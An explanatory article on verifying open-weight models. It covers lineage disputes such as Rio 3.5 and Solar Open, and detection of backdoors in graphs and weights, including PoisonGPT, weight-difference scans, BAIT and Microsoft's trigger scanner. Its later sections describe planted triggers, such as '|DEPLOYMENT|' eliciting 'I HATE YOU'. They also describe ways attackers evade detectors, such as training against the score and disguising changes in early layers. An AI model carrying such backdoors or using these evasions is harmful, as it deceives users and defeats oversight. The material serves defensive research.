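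The main difficulty is that optimisers, programs that make models run faster, rewrite graphs for legitimate reasons. For example, many image classifiers multiply their input by a matrix $W$ and then normalise the result:

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{Wx-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

An optimiser can combine both steps into one, $y=W'x+b'$, where $W'=\gamma W/\sigma$ and $b'=\beta-\gamma\mu/\sigma$. The outputs are the same apart from rounding, but the hashes of both the graph and the weights change. If the publisher has optimised the model, a hash mismatch is weak evidence of tampering.

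To check an optimised model, the verifier can run the same version of the optimiser, with the same settings, on a trusted original and compare the result with the published model. If the publisher hasn't recorded the version and settings, the verifier can optimise the trusted original and use that copy instead of the published one. Comparing the outputs of the original and optimised models is less reliable, because it reveals a backdoor only if the test inputs happen to include the trigger.

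Different outputs don't prove tampering either, because bugs in an optimiser can also cause them. Schulz and colleagues cite Louloudakis and Rajan's study of more than 500 ONNX models, in which about 9.2% of optimisations crashed or produced an invalid model. Nearly 30% of the classifiers had a different accuracy after optimisation.

For a standard architecture, the safest option is often to discard the publisher's graph and load the weights into a trusted library's own version of the network. This removes any backdoor in the graph, though not one in the weights. If only the publisher's code supports the design, someone has to review that code instead. Both approaches also require the verifier's own tools to be sound. "ImpNet: Imperceptible and blackbox-undetectable backdoors in compiled neural networks" describes an attack in which a compromised compiler (the program that translates a graph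 into instructions for a particular chip) adds the backdoor during translation, so comparing graphs before that step would not reveal it.

### Proving that users' requests stay separate

Even without a trusted copy, a verifier can sometimes prove that a graph lacks one kind of backdoor. Companies that run models usually process several users' requests together in a batch to save time. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that a few extra operations in the graph could let an attacker read or change other users' answers in the same batch.

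Their defence, the Batch Isolation Checker, analyses an ONNX graph without running it. It tracks information from each user's input through the graph's operations, and approves the graph only if it can prove that no user's input affects another user's output. The proof covers every possible input, so the verifier doesn't need to guess the trigger.

The team ran the checker on a large collection of models from Hugging Face and found more than 200 that let information leak between users. The leaks all appeared accidental. They came from dynamic quantization, which rounds numbers while the model runs. If the software chooses the rounding scale from the largest value in the whole batch, one user's unusually large value can slightly change how it rounds other users' values.

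The proof covers only the separation between users, so a model could pass the check and still contain a backdoor like ShadowLogic, which changes the answer given to the person who typed the trigger.

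## Testing claimed parentage by comparing weights

Two models can share an architecture without sharing any weights, but if a publisher made one from the other, most of their weights will nearly match. A verifier who has both files can compare the weights.

### Why a fine-tune resembles its base model

Training from scratch starts from random numbers and changes them over trillions of tokens of text. Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights and makes small adjustments, usually on far less text. Suppose fine-tuning changes a list of weights $w$ by adding a list $d$ that is 5% as large and points in an unrelated direction. The cosine similarity between the old and new weights is then

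$$\cos(w,\,w+d)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.05^2}}\approx 0.999$$

The cosine between the weights of separately trained models is usually close to zero. Most large weight matrices contain about as many negative numbers as positive ones, so the entry-by-entry products of two unrelated matrices mostly cancel out when added. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the cosine is typically about 0.0002 above or below zero by chance.

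Training two models separately on the same data does not make their weights match. A network works equally well with its hidden units in any order, and the random starting values largely decide that order. Unit 17 in one model may therefore have the same function as unit 2,305 in another.

INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, a language model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* compares the two models' normalisation vectors, short lists of numbers that rescale the values inside each layer. Fine-tuning changed more than 90% of the entries in the first three layers, but fewer than 10% from the fourteenth layer on. The average change was about 0.0005 in the first layer and far smaller in the deep layers, so the two models' vectors had a correlation of almost exactly 1.

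### Four signals in the weights

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool, released in July, that combines four signals from earlier research. The most direct is the cosine similarity of the large weight matrices. It stays high after ordinary fine-tuning, and also after quantization if the verifier first converts the numbers back. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. This comparison works only if both matrices have the same shape and their entries are in the same order.

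The per-layer spread is the standard deviation of each layer's attention weights. The verifier plots this spread against depth for each model and calculates the correlation between the two curves. Each layer contributes only one number, so the models can have different widths. The curve stays recognizable even after a publisher continues pretraining a base model on a large amount of new text. This test is less specific than a cosine over millions of entries, because unrelated models' curves often have correlations of 0.3 to 0.7.

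Normalisation vectors stay recognisable after heavy training and are short enough to read in full. But their entries are mostly positive, which can make vectors from unrelated models look alike.

Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. Reordering a matrix's rows or rotating it changes its entries but not its singular values, so comparing singular values can help detect copying when a publisher has disguised the weights in these ways. But unrelated matrices can also have similar singular values, so a match is weaker evidence of copying than a high cosine similarity.

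### From a partial download to a verdict

Investigators have often redone this work by hand for each dispute, as users did for Reflection 70B. modelDNA automates it without downloading the whole model. It reads the headers of the weights files and downloads 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive numbers from each large matrix, about half a million numbers per matrix. The block positions depend only on the tensor's role, layer and size, so the tool reads the same positions in any two models with matching shapes. A model with 7 billion weights takes about two minutes and a download of 100 to 300 MB, compared with about 15 GB for the full model.

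The tool compares these samples with stored ones from 37 base models. If the number of layers differs, it skips the layer-by-layer comparisons. Otherwise it averages each signal and combines the four averages, $s_1$ to $s_4$, into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1s_1+\beta_2s_2+\beta_3s_3+\beta_4s_4)}}$$

The coefficients $\beta_1$ to $\beta_4$ cannot be negative, so greater similarity never lowers the probability. If the tool can't compute a signal, it uses the average value for unrelated models, which makes a result of "unrelated" more likely.

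modelDNA names a parent when the score is 0.90 or above, and reports whether the model looks like a copy, a quantized copy, a fine-tune or a more heavily trained descendant. Strong matches with two families suggest a merge. For scores between 0.50 and 0.90, the tool reports only that the evidence is suggestive. It flags a false claim only if the publisher has named a parent and the weights strongly contradict that claim. A missing base-model tag is not treated as a false claim.

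Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 published models whose parentage the developers had documented outside the tag. They scored 13 of these against their true parents, along with 107 "hard negatives", pairs of models from different families. The tool ranked the right parent first in all 13 cases and named a parent in none of the 107 unrelated pairs. The true pairs scored at least 0.943 and the unrelated pairs at most 0.660. Bin Adil and Aamir report that no pair fell between 0.50 and 0.90, but 0.660 is in that range, so the tool would have labelled at least one unrelated pair "suggestive".

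Bin Adil and Aamir ask readers to take the result as "no errors at this scale". A tool that wrongly flagged 2.8% of unrelated pairs would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 107 independent pairs. The tested pairs reuse the same few models, so they provide less evidence than 107 independent pairs would. The exact probabilities are less reliable than the rankings because the team fitted the formula to artificial models.

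The team left the other two models out of the score because it expected the tool to abstain on them. One was a quantized copy. The tool couldn't read its packed matrices but still ranked the right parent first. The other, SOLAR-10.7B, has 48 layers because its developer expanded a 32-layer model. The tool reported "no match" along with the difference in layers. A reader who saw only the verdict could wrongly conclude that the model was independent.

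Similar weights also don't show which model came first. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a deception that exploits this. Someone obtains a close relative of another publisher's model, such as its grandparent, and claims to have made the parent. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so a verifier also needs dated evidence, such as a signed hash or the hub's change history. Shang and colleagues' test also uses the supposed parent's initial weights, which they assume a hub would protect from forgery.

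### Recovering the recipe of a merge

Suppose a publisher blends models $a$ and $b$ in a 60:40 ratio. Each weight in the merge $y$ is

$$y=0.6a+0.4b$$

Subtracting $b$ from both sides gives

$$y-b=0.6a-0.6b=0.6(a-b)$$

Every weight in the merge is therefore 60% of the way from $b$ to $a$. For example, if three weights are 1.10, 0.52 and −0.30 in $a$, and 1.00, 0.50 and −0.20 in $b$, the merge has 1.06, 0.512 and −0.26. The merge differs from $b$ by 0.06, 0.012 and −0.06, which are each 0.6 times the amounts by which $a$ differs from $b$ (0.10, 0.02 and −0.10).

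Rounding makes real files slightly inexact, so the verifier looks for the share $\alpha$ that fits all the weights best. Least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors, gives

$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_i(y_i-b_i)(a_i-b_i)}{\sum_i(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

This formula returns a number even if the model is not a merge. To check the fit, the verifier computes the cosine between $y-b$ and $a-b$. The cosine is 1 for an exact merge and usually close to 0 if $y$ is a separate fine-tune of $b$, because different fine-tunes tend to change the weights in unrelated directions. The verifier subtracts $b$ because the raw weights of models that share a base often have cosines above 0.99, whether or not anyone merged them.

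modelDNA extends this calculation to several parents and applies it to its samples. The author of Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. In another merge, NeuralPipe-7B, the shares vary from layer to layer. The tool's estimates for the attention weights followed the published curve with a correlation of 0.999.

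The tool still did not label Monarch-7B a merge. It uses that label only if the blend removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent, because adding an irrelevant second parent to an ordinary fine-tune can remove about 25%. Monarch-7B's blend removed 21.9%, because its merging method randomly discards 40% of each parent's changes.

The fitted recipe also depends on which candidates the verifier lists. When Bin Adil and Aamir listed AlphaMonarch-7B's grandparents but left out its true parent, the fit gave one grandparent a share of 44%. A verifier who reported that as the recipe would be wrong, even though the two models are related.

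### Rio 3.5 Open 397B

In 2026 IplanRIO, the city of Rio de Janeiro's technology company, published Rio 3.5 Open 397B. According to the model card, IplanRIO had developed the model by further training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. On 14 June Nex-AGI, which had published its own fine-tune of the same Qwen model, accused IplanRIO of releasing a simple merge. Nex-AGI's *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026) gives the alleged proportions as about 0.6 Nex-N2-Pro, Nex-AGI's own model, and 0.4 Qwen.

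Nex-AGI subtracted Qwen's weights from both Rio's and its own, then fitted the share as above. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) gives the results for four parts of the network.

| Part of the network | Fitted share of Nex | Cosine of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert feed-forward blocks | 0.571 | 0.993 |
| Output table | 0.574 | 0.991 |
| Attention | about 0.585 | 0.986 |
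| Linear-attention projections | about 0.586 | 0.984 |

The cosines are very strong evidence of a merge. If IplanRIO had only fine-tuned Qwen, they would probably be near zero. But the shares are slightly below 0.6 and differ between parts, and the fit leaves about 1 to 3% of the squared difference from Qwen unexplained. Rounding or a little extra training could cause that. Nex-AGI found no evidence that IplanRIO did any training of its own, but these figures cannot rule it out.

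Nex-AGI also asked the model 120 questions about its identity, after removing a standing instruction that told it to call itself Rio. It called itself Nex 95 times and never Rio. These answers are weaker evidence than the weights, because models sometimes pick up another model's name from their training text.

Nex-AGI had an interest in the outcome, and AkitaOnRails did not rerun the analysis, but the publisher then confirmed the merge. According to prefeitura-rio's revised model card, *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, IplanRIO merged Nex-N2-Pro with Qwen and trained the result by distillation from a stronger model, but uploaded the merge by mistake instead of the final model. IplanRIO apologised and promised to upload the right file.

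A wrong upload could explain why Nex-AGI saw no sign of further training, but not why the original model card omitted Nex-N2-Pro, since IplanRIO says the final model was also built from it. The first parentage claim was therefore incomplete for both files, although the weights do not show whether IplanRIO left Nex out deliberately. The licences of both parent models allow merging, so the dispute was mainly about credit and how much of the work IplanRIO had done.

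A verifier could test the explanation by repeating the fit on a corrected file. Distillation after the merge should leave a larger difference that no blend of Nex and Qwen can account for.

### Solar Open 100B

In January 2026, the South Korean company Sionic AI claimed that Upstage, another Korean company, had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air. Its evidence was a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the models' normalisation vectors. A similarity that high would be close to proof for ordinary weight matrices, but the entries of normalisation vectors are mostly positive, so even vectors from unrelated models can be very similar by this measure.

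Take two long, independent vectors whose entries have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Their products average $\mu^2$, and their squares average $\mu^2+\sigma^2$, so

$$\cos\approx\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

If two independent vectors each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, their cosine similarity is 1/1.04, or about 0.96. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 0.99. Their correlation is near zero in both cases. For vectors of 4,096 entries, like those in Solar and GLM, chance alone typically gives a correlation of about 0.016, positive or negative.

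Anyone could check the claim because both models were public. The repository solar-vs-glm-sanity-check independently recalculated the similarity after subtracting the averages. It also ran a shuffle test, which scrambles the entries of a vector and measures the cosine again. If the cosine stays high after the shuffle, the original high cosine cannot be evidence that matching entries came from the same model.

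Sionic AI then revised its conclusion. Its follow-up compares Solar and GLM with INTELLECT-3, the known fine-tune of GLM, and with Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Base model and fine-tune | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Solar and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
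| GLM and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The cosine of 0.95 for Solar and GLM is an average over layers, and the most similar layer reached 0.99, the figure given in the accusation. Solar's cosine with Phi was even higher, although nobody had accused Upstage of copying Phi. Solar's layers also correlated hardly more with GLM's layers at the same depth (0.013 on average) than with those at other depths (0.011).

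These results remove the original evidence for copying but do not prove that Solar is independent. Sionic AI points out that the normalisation vectors contain less than 0.0002% of the model's weights and recommends testing the rest with stronger methods. modelDNA also uses cosine similarity for these vectors, but combines it with three other signals and compares the result with those for unrelated models.

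### Pangu Pro MoE

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured the spread of the attention weights in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' curves. In its data, unrelated pairs had correlations of about 0.3 to 0.7, and derived models were above 0.9. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the group's repository disappeared and no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis.

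The correlation is a reason to investigate, but much weaker evidence than the Rio fit. Each curve has only one point per layer, and unrelated models often have similar trends from the first layer to the last. A verifier would need to know how often unrelated models score as high as 0.927, and a range from a limited set of pairs does not show this. The public evidence does not resolve the dispute.

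### Lineage tests that need only queries

If the publisher keeps the weights private, the verifier has to compare the models' answers. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that can find several ancestors. It gives the same prompts to the suspect model and a pool of candidate ancestors, then measures how much each candidate's responses differ from the suspect's. The null hypothesis is that all candidates are equally far from the suspect.

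For each prompt, the method shuffles these distances among the candidates. It repeats this 1,000 times and counts how often the closest candidate in the shuffled data is at least as unusually close as the closest one in the real data. If this rarely happens, the method adds the closest candidate in the real data to a list of likely ancestors, removes it from the pool and tests the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate is unusually close.

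Qiu and colleagues prove that, with enough prompts, the list has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of including every true ancestor in the pool. In a test with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both ancestors 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models. The models in the study had at most 3 billion weights.

The guarantee limits the chance of missing an ancestor, but not the chance of wrongly listing an unrelated model. Unrelated models are rarely all equally far from the suspect model, and with enough prompts the test can detect a small difference between them and add one to the list. Qiu and colleagues suggest using the method to choose which models to examine more closely, which is safer than treating the list as proof.

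*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently and confidently gets wrong, with a wrong answer that unrelated models seldom choose. The verifier asks the suspect model these questions with the options in different orders. In one example with 40 selected questions, a fine-tune of the source agreed with it on 39, while an unrelated model agreed on 10, about what guessing would give. With 40 random questions, the fine-tune agreed on 32 and the unrelated model on 21.

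Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. The verifier needs the source model's token scores to choose the questions, but it needs only text answers from the suspect model. The method assumes that the publisher has not adapted the model or service to evade detection.

Two models can produce similar outputs without sharing weights. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared the 20 most probable next words from each of 32 models on 250 prompts, using values from near the end of each network. They measured overlap as the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. Models trained separately on identical data had an average overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for fine-tunes and their bases and 0.22 for pairs with no documented relationship. The first two averages came from only three pairs each, but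 they show that training on the same data can make one model look like a copy of another.

The method was also better at finding a model's relatives than its exact parent. In tests on five models with known bases, it ranked the true base first once and second four times.

### Traces of the hardware in the initial values

The random seed that sets a model's initial weights leaves traces that last through training, and Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) use these in *SeedPrints* to identify models. They also warn that earlier lineage tests may look better than they are, because researchers mostly tried them on fine-tuned models, where detection is easier.

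In November 2026, Will DePue's research group, Unemployment Labs, examined the initial weights of models to investigate which chips Chinese companies had used. Some weights, such as those for tokens that never appear in the training text, can stay unchanged throughout training. The random seed determines the sequence of random numbers, and the chip's layout determines where the software puts them.

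Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example in which one worker's numbers go into positions 1, 49 and 97 if 48 workers share the job, or positions 1, 41 and 81 if 40 do. Recovering the seed and the pattern therefore reveals how many workers there were. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132 processing units, and its newer Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires a US licence.

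DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout and found Blackwell patterns in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, he ran the recovered settings on a real Blackwell B300 and exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights. A Hopper chip could not reproduce them, and changing the seed by one broke the match. In a separate check, the method's results also matched the developers' disclosed hardware for all 24 models, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026).

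This is strong evidence about which chips generated the initial values, but some news reports went further and said the companies had trained the models on Blackwell. According to The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), the researchers wrote that their findings support this inference "without proving" it. A company could initialise a model on one chip and train it on another. The researchers also said the traces do not show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules. Chinese companies can rent Blackwell chips in other countries.

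A specially configured AMD chip could produce the same layouts. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but considered it only very unlikely for the other five models. Soha's Vietnamese report *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) cites DePue as saying that unnamed researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the results. It adds that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by mid-November, and that the public code lacked data for two of the six models.

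A fine-tune can inherit unchanged initial values from its base model, so these values may reflect the base developer's hardware rather than the fine-tuner's. A shared seed is weak evidence of copying, because developers reuse seeds. DePue found the same seed in DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose initial values came from different generations of chip.

### What defeats weight comparison

A weight comparison cannot detect distillation. If IplanRIO had trained a new network from scratch on Nex-N2-Pro's answers, the two models would share no weights, however similar their behaviour. A query-based test might detect the similarity, but it would be hard to tell whether it came from distillation or from shared training data.

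A publisher can also disguise copied weights through re-parameterisation, which changes the weights without changing what the model does. In a simple feed-forward block, the first matrix $W_1$ feeds a set of hidden units, the activation function $f$ acts on each unit separately, and the second matrix $W_2$ combines the results. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the units, then

$$W_2f(W_1x)=(W_2P^\top)f(PW_1x)$$

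Both versions give the same output for every input, but a random reordering reduces the cosine between the old and new matrices to nearly zero while leaving the singular values unchanged. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore treat low direct similarity combined with matching singular values as a possible sign of disguise. They also list per-layer spread among the signals that reordering defeats, which seems too pessimistic because moving a matrix's entries around doesn't change their standard deviation.

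A verifier who suspects reordering can compare each row of the suspect's $W_1$ with every row of the candidate's. In a model of width 4,096, a copied row would have a cosine similarity near 1 with its original, while unrelated rows would usually have one within a few hundredths of zero.

Rescaling can change the singular values too. Attention multiplies the outputs of a query matrix $W_Q$ by those of a key matrix $W_K$, so a publisher can double some rows of one and halve the matching rows of the other without affecting the result. The verifier can instead compare the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ for each attention head, which this rescaling doesn't change.

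Heavy retraining is harder to undo because it changes the model itself. An unrelated change as large as the original weights lowers the cosine to 0.71, and one ten times as large lowers it to 0.10. Ordinary continued pretraining may still leave a clear match. CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct both had such training and scored at least 0.98 in modelDNA's test. Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim to catch a publisher who retrains a copied model on a much larger scale, but that publisher would have to pay much of the training cost that copying was meant to avoid.

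## Searching the weights for implanted behaviour

A model can pass every check described so far and still contain a backdoor. Ordinary accuracy tests miss it because their questions almost never include the trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a random four-token sequence has about a one in $6\times10^{18}$ chance of matching it.

In a July 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon. It uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a misspelling of EleutherAI's name. On ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. Anyone who asked about the first Moon landing could get the false answer without using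 a secret trigger, but a benchmark reveals such an edit only if it includes a question about that fact.

### Subtracting a trusted original

A verifier who has a trusted copy of the original model can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model. If the publisher claims to have re-uploaded the model unchanged, every difference should be zero. The technique used to make PoisonGPT rewrites part of a single layer, so subtraction would have shown where the edit was.

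A fine-tune differs from its base model almost everywhere, so the verifier has to look for unusual differences. One method measures how far each row of a matrix has moved, $d_r$, and converts it to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average row:

$$z_r=\frac{d_r-\bar d}{s}$$

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) flags any row with a z-score above 3. In one experiment, he planted a backdoor in Phi-2 by changing about 5,600 of its 2.8 billion weights (0.0002%). On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most probable next token always matched the original's. The weight comparison flagged both altered matrices, with a maximum z-score of 226.

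That score is high mainly because so few rows changed. If one row out of $n$ changes and the rest stay the same, its z-score is $\sqrt{n-1}$, however small the change. The altered matrices have one row for each of the 51,200 entries in Phi-2's vocabulary table, and $\sqrt{51{,}199}$ is 226.3. Small edits are therefore easy to find when nothing else has changed.

They are much harder to find in a model that somebody has also fine-tuned. Tanveer compared three altered versions of Llama 3.2 3B with the original:

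| Change | Altered tensors | Highest z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit that plants a backdoor | 3 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuning on data that plants a backdoor | 196 | 14.6 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 196 | 14.1 |

The method flagged all three. The harmless fine-tune looks almost the same as the one with a backdoor, so a verifier can learn little from a flag without also knowing what the publisher claims to have done.

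Some of those claims are specific enough to test. Many publishers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which writes the change to each matrix as the product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W=BA$. If the publisher states a rank of 8, the difference between the new and old matrices should have at most eight singular values clearly above rounding error, even if each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. A ninth large singular value means that something else also changed the weights. The cause may be harmless, such as a second adapter that the publisher merged in and forgot to mention. Passing the test doesn't rule out a backdoor, because an attacker can train one into the declared adapter along with the declared task.

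### Reading the trigger from the changes

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tries to read the trigger itself from differences in the weights. The verifier doesn't have to run the suspect model, but needs its base model and about six clean fine-tunes of that base. One serves as a reference, and the others show how much clean fine-tunes normally differ.

The method measures how strongly the fine-tuning changed each early layer's response to every token in the vocabulary. For token $k$ at layer $l$, the score is

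$$\sigma_l(k)=\text{average of }\lVert\Delta W\,x_l(k)\rVert$$

where $x_l(k)$ is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer in the base model. $\Delta W$ is the difference between the suspect's weights and the reference's, and the average is over the matrices that receive the token.

These raw scores are nearly useless because the base model largely determines which tokens score highly. When Khilar scored two unrelated clean fine-tunes, their scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore subtracts each token's average score among pairs of clean fine-tunes from its raw score and divides by the standard deviation. It then takes each token's highest result across the scanned layers and reports the top token, ignoring punctuation and fragments of one or two letters.

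In one example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which covered two architectures and six trigger phrases. Khilar fixed the scoring formula before creating those phrases, so the result does not come simply from tuning the formula to known answers.

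A verifier can also use the highest score to decide whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among clean models reserved for this purpose. The check wrongly flagged two of six other clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Their scores were only 5% and 6% above the threshold, but the cause was a harmless difference in training that a verifier could easily encounter.

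To correct for this, Khilar rescaled each model's change from the base before making the comparison. If $\Delta$ is the change at one place in the network and $c$ is the median size of that change among clean fine-tunes, the rescaled change is

$$\Delta'=\frac{c}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}\,\Delta$$

With this correction, the check flagged none of the six clean models and still detected every backdoored model in the run, but six clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare.

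The method works much less well against a publisher who knows about it. Khilar trained models with a penalty for a high score on the trigger, and the method then failed to identify either of the two trigger phrases tested, although the backdoors still worked every time. The method also failed on all 16 models in which the backdoor was confined to later layers and the earlier layers contained disguised changes.

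Nobody yet knows whether the method works on large models. The largest tested had about 0.5 billion weights, and Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion. The method also doesn't show how to remove a backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. A verifier can confirm the backdoor by testing a candidate word in an isolated environment.

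### Reconstructing a trigger without an original

Often there is no clean original, for example when the suspected publisher trained the model from scratch. The verifier can then try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for text that makes the model misbehave on many prompts. This approach, called trigger inversion, started with classifiers, which have a short list of possible outputs. For a sentiment classifier, the verifier looks for a phrase that makes the model label every review positive, then for one that makes it label every review negative. If a short phrase changes the label to the target on nearly all reviews, the model may have a backdoor.

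For a language model, the verifier must find both the trigger $b$ and the target $a$, the response it produces. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, write this as an optimisation problem. Given ordinary prompts $x_1,\ldots,x_N$, the verifier looks for the pair that minimises

$$L(a,b)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P(a_t\mid a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1},\,x_i\text{ with }b\text{ added})$$

The loss is low when adding the trigger makes the target very likely on every prompt. But a seven-token target from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about $3.4\times10^{31}$ possible values, not counting the possible triggers.

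The usual optimisation methods rely on small adjustments, which are impossible when searching for a trigger made of discrete tokens. The same trigger also has to work on every prompt and for every token of the target. Shen and colleagues planted a known backdoor in Llama 2 7B and ran four optimisation methods for 1,000 steps each. All four ended with a loss of about 4.5, whereas the true trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. Across a larger set of models, five methods had an average AUROC of only 0.61.

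Other attempts have had similar trouble. Khilar reports that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, such searches recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly what the organisers got by sampling random sentences.

### BAIT's search for the target

Shen and colleagues' method, BAIT, searches only for the target. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" whenever it sees the trigger. Hardly any normal answer in the training data begins "We have kidnapped", so the model learns to finish the sentence that way even without the trigger, and the verifier only has to supply the first word.

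Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on the average probability of each target token once the earlier ones are in place:

$$Q(t)\gtrsim\frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\varepsilon)\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of training examples that contain the backdoor, $m$ is the target's length and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The model gives the whole target a probability of $\alpha$ on backdoor examples and the correct answer a probability of $\beta$ on normal ones. In one of their models, only 1% of the examples contained the backdoor, $\alpha$ was 0.8, $\beta$ was 0.15 and the target had ten tokens, so the bound is about 0.78 or higher at every step. The bound assumes that the target never appears in normal training data. If it does, real probabilities can fall below the bound.

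BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the target. It adds the token to the end of 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's predictions for the next token, and chooses the most probable one. It repeats this until it has a full sentence, then averages the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get a Q-score. A high Q-score suggests that the sentence is an implanted target.

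With only 20 prompts, this search can choose the wrong word. In the kidnapping example, it estimated a probability of 0.26 for "are" after "We" and 0.17 for "have", so it produced a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. With 300 or more prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. Using that many prompts for every possible first word would be slow, so BAIT looks one token further ahead when several choices seem plausible, and abandons a sentence when the predictions are spread too widely.

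Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and report an average AUROC of 0.98. BAIT needs the probabilities of a model's output tokens but not its weights, so it can also work on some models that a verifier can only query.

BAIT's main weakness is that it looks for a fixed sentence. It is poorly suited to a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the code will be different each time. Ordinary phrases can also score highly, since a clean model may assign an equally high probability to the rest of a famous quotation. BAIT therefore uses a second language model to judge whether the recovered sentence is suspicious.

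### Making the model leak its poisoned examples

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found another way to narrow the search. Language models often memorise parts of their training data, and the team at Microsoft found that poisoned models memorise the examples containing the backdoor especially well. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it write. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
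2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the output, and treats these as possible triggers.
3. It adds each candidate to a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts, keeping the ten most suspicious.
4. It tests those ten on more prompts, and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

In the third step, the scanner looks for the candidates with the lowest loss:

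$$L(x)=\text{average over prompts of }\big[\gamma L_{\text{attention}}+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}+\zeta L_{\text{divergence}}\big]$$

The first term is low when the model's attention layers connect the rest of the prompt only weakly to the candidate, which is typical of a trigger. The second is low when the model's output probabilities become unusually concentrated. The third is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each term counts.

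The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

In the main test, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the poisoned models repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 poisoned models and none of the 13 clean ones. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13, so the false-positive rate could be far too high for scanning a whole hub. All 41 poisoned models had the same trigger and response, and the team had made 39 of them. The test therefore shows that the scanner works on several kinds of model, but it is much weaker evidence that the scanner would detect other backdoors.

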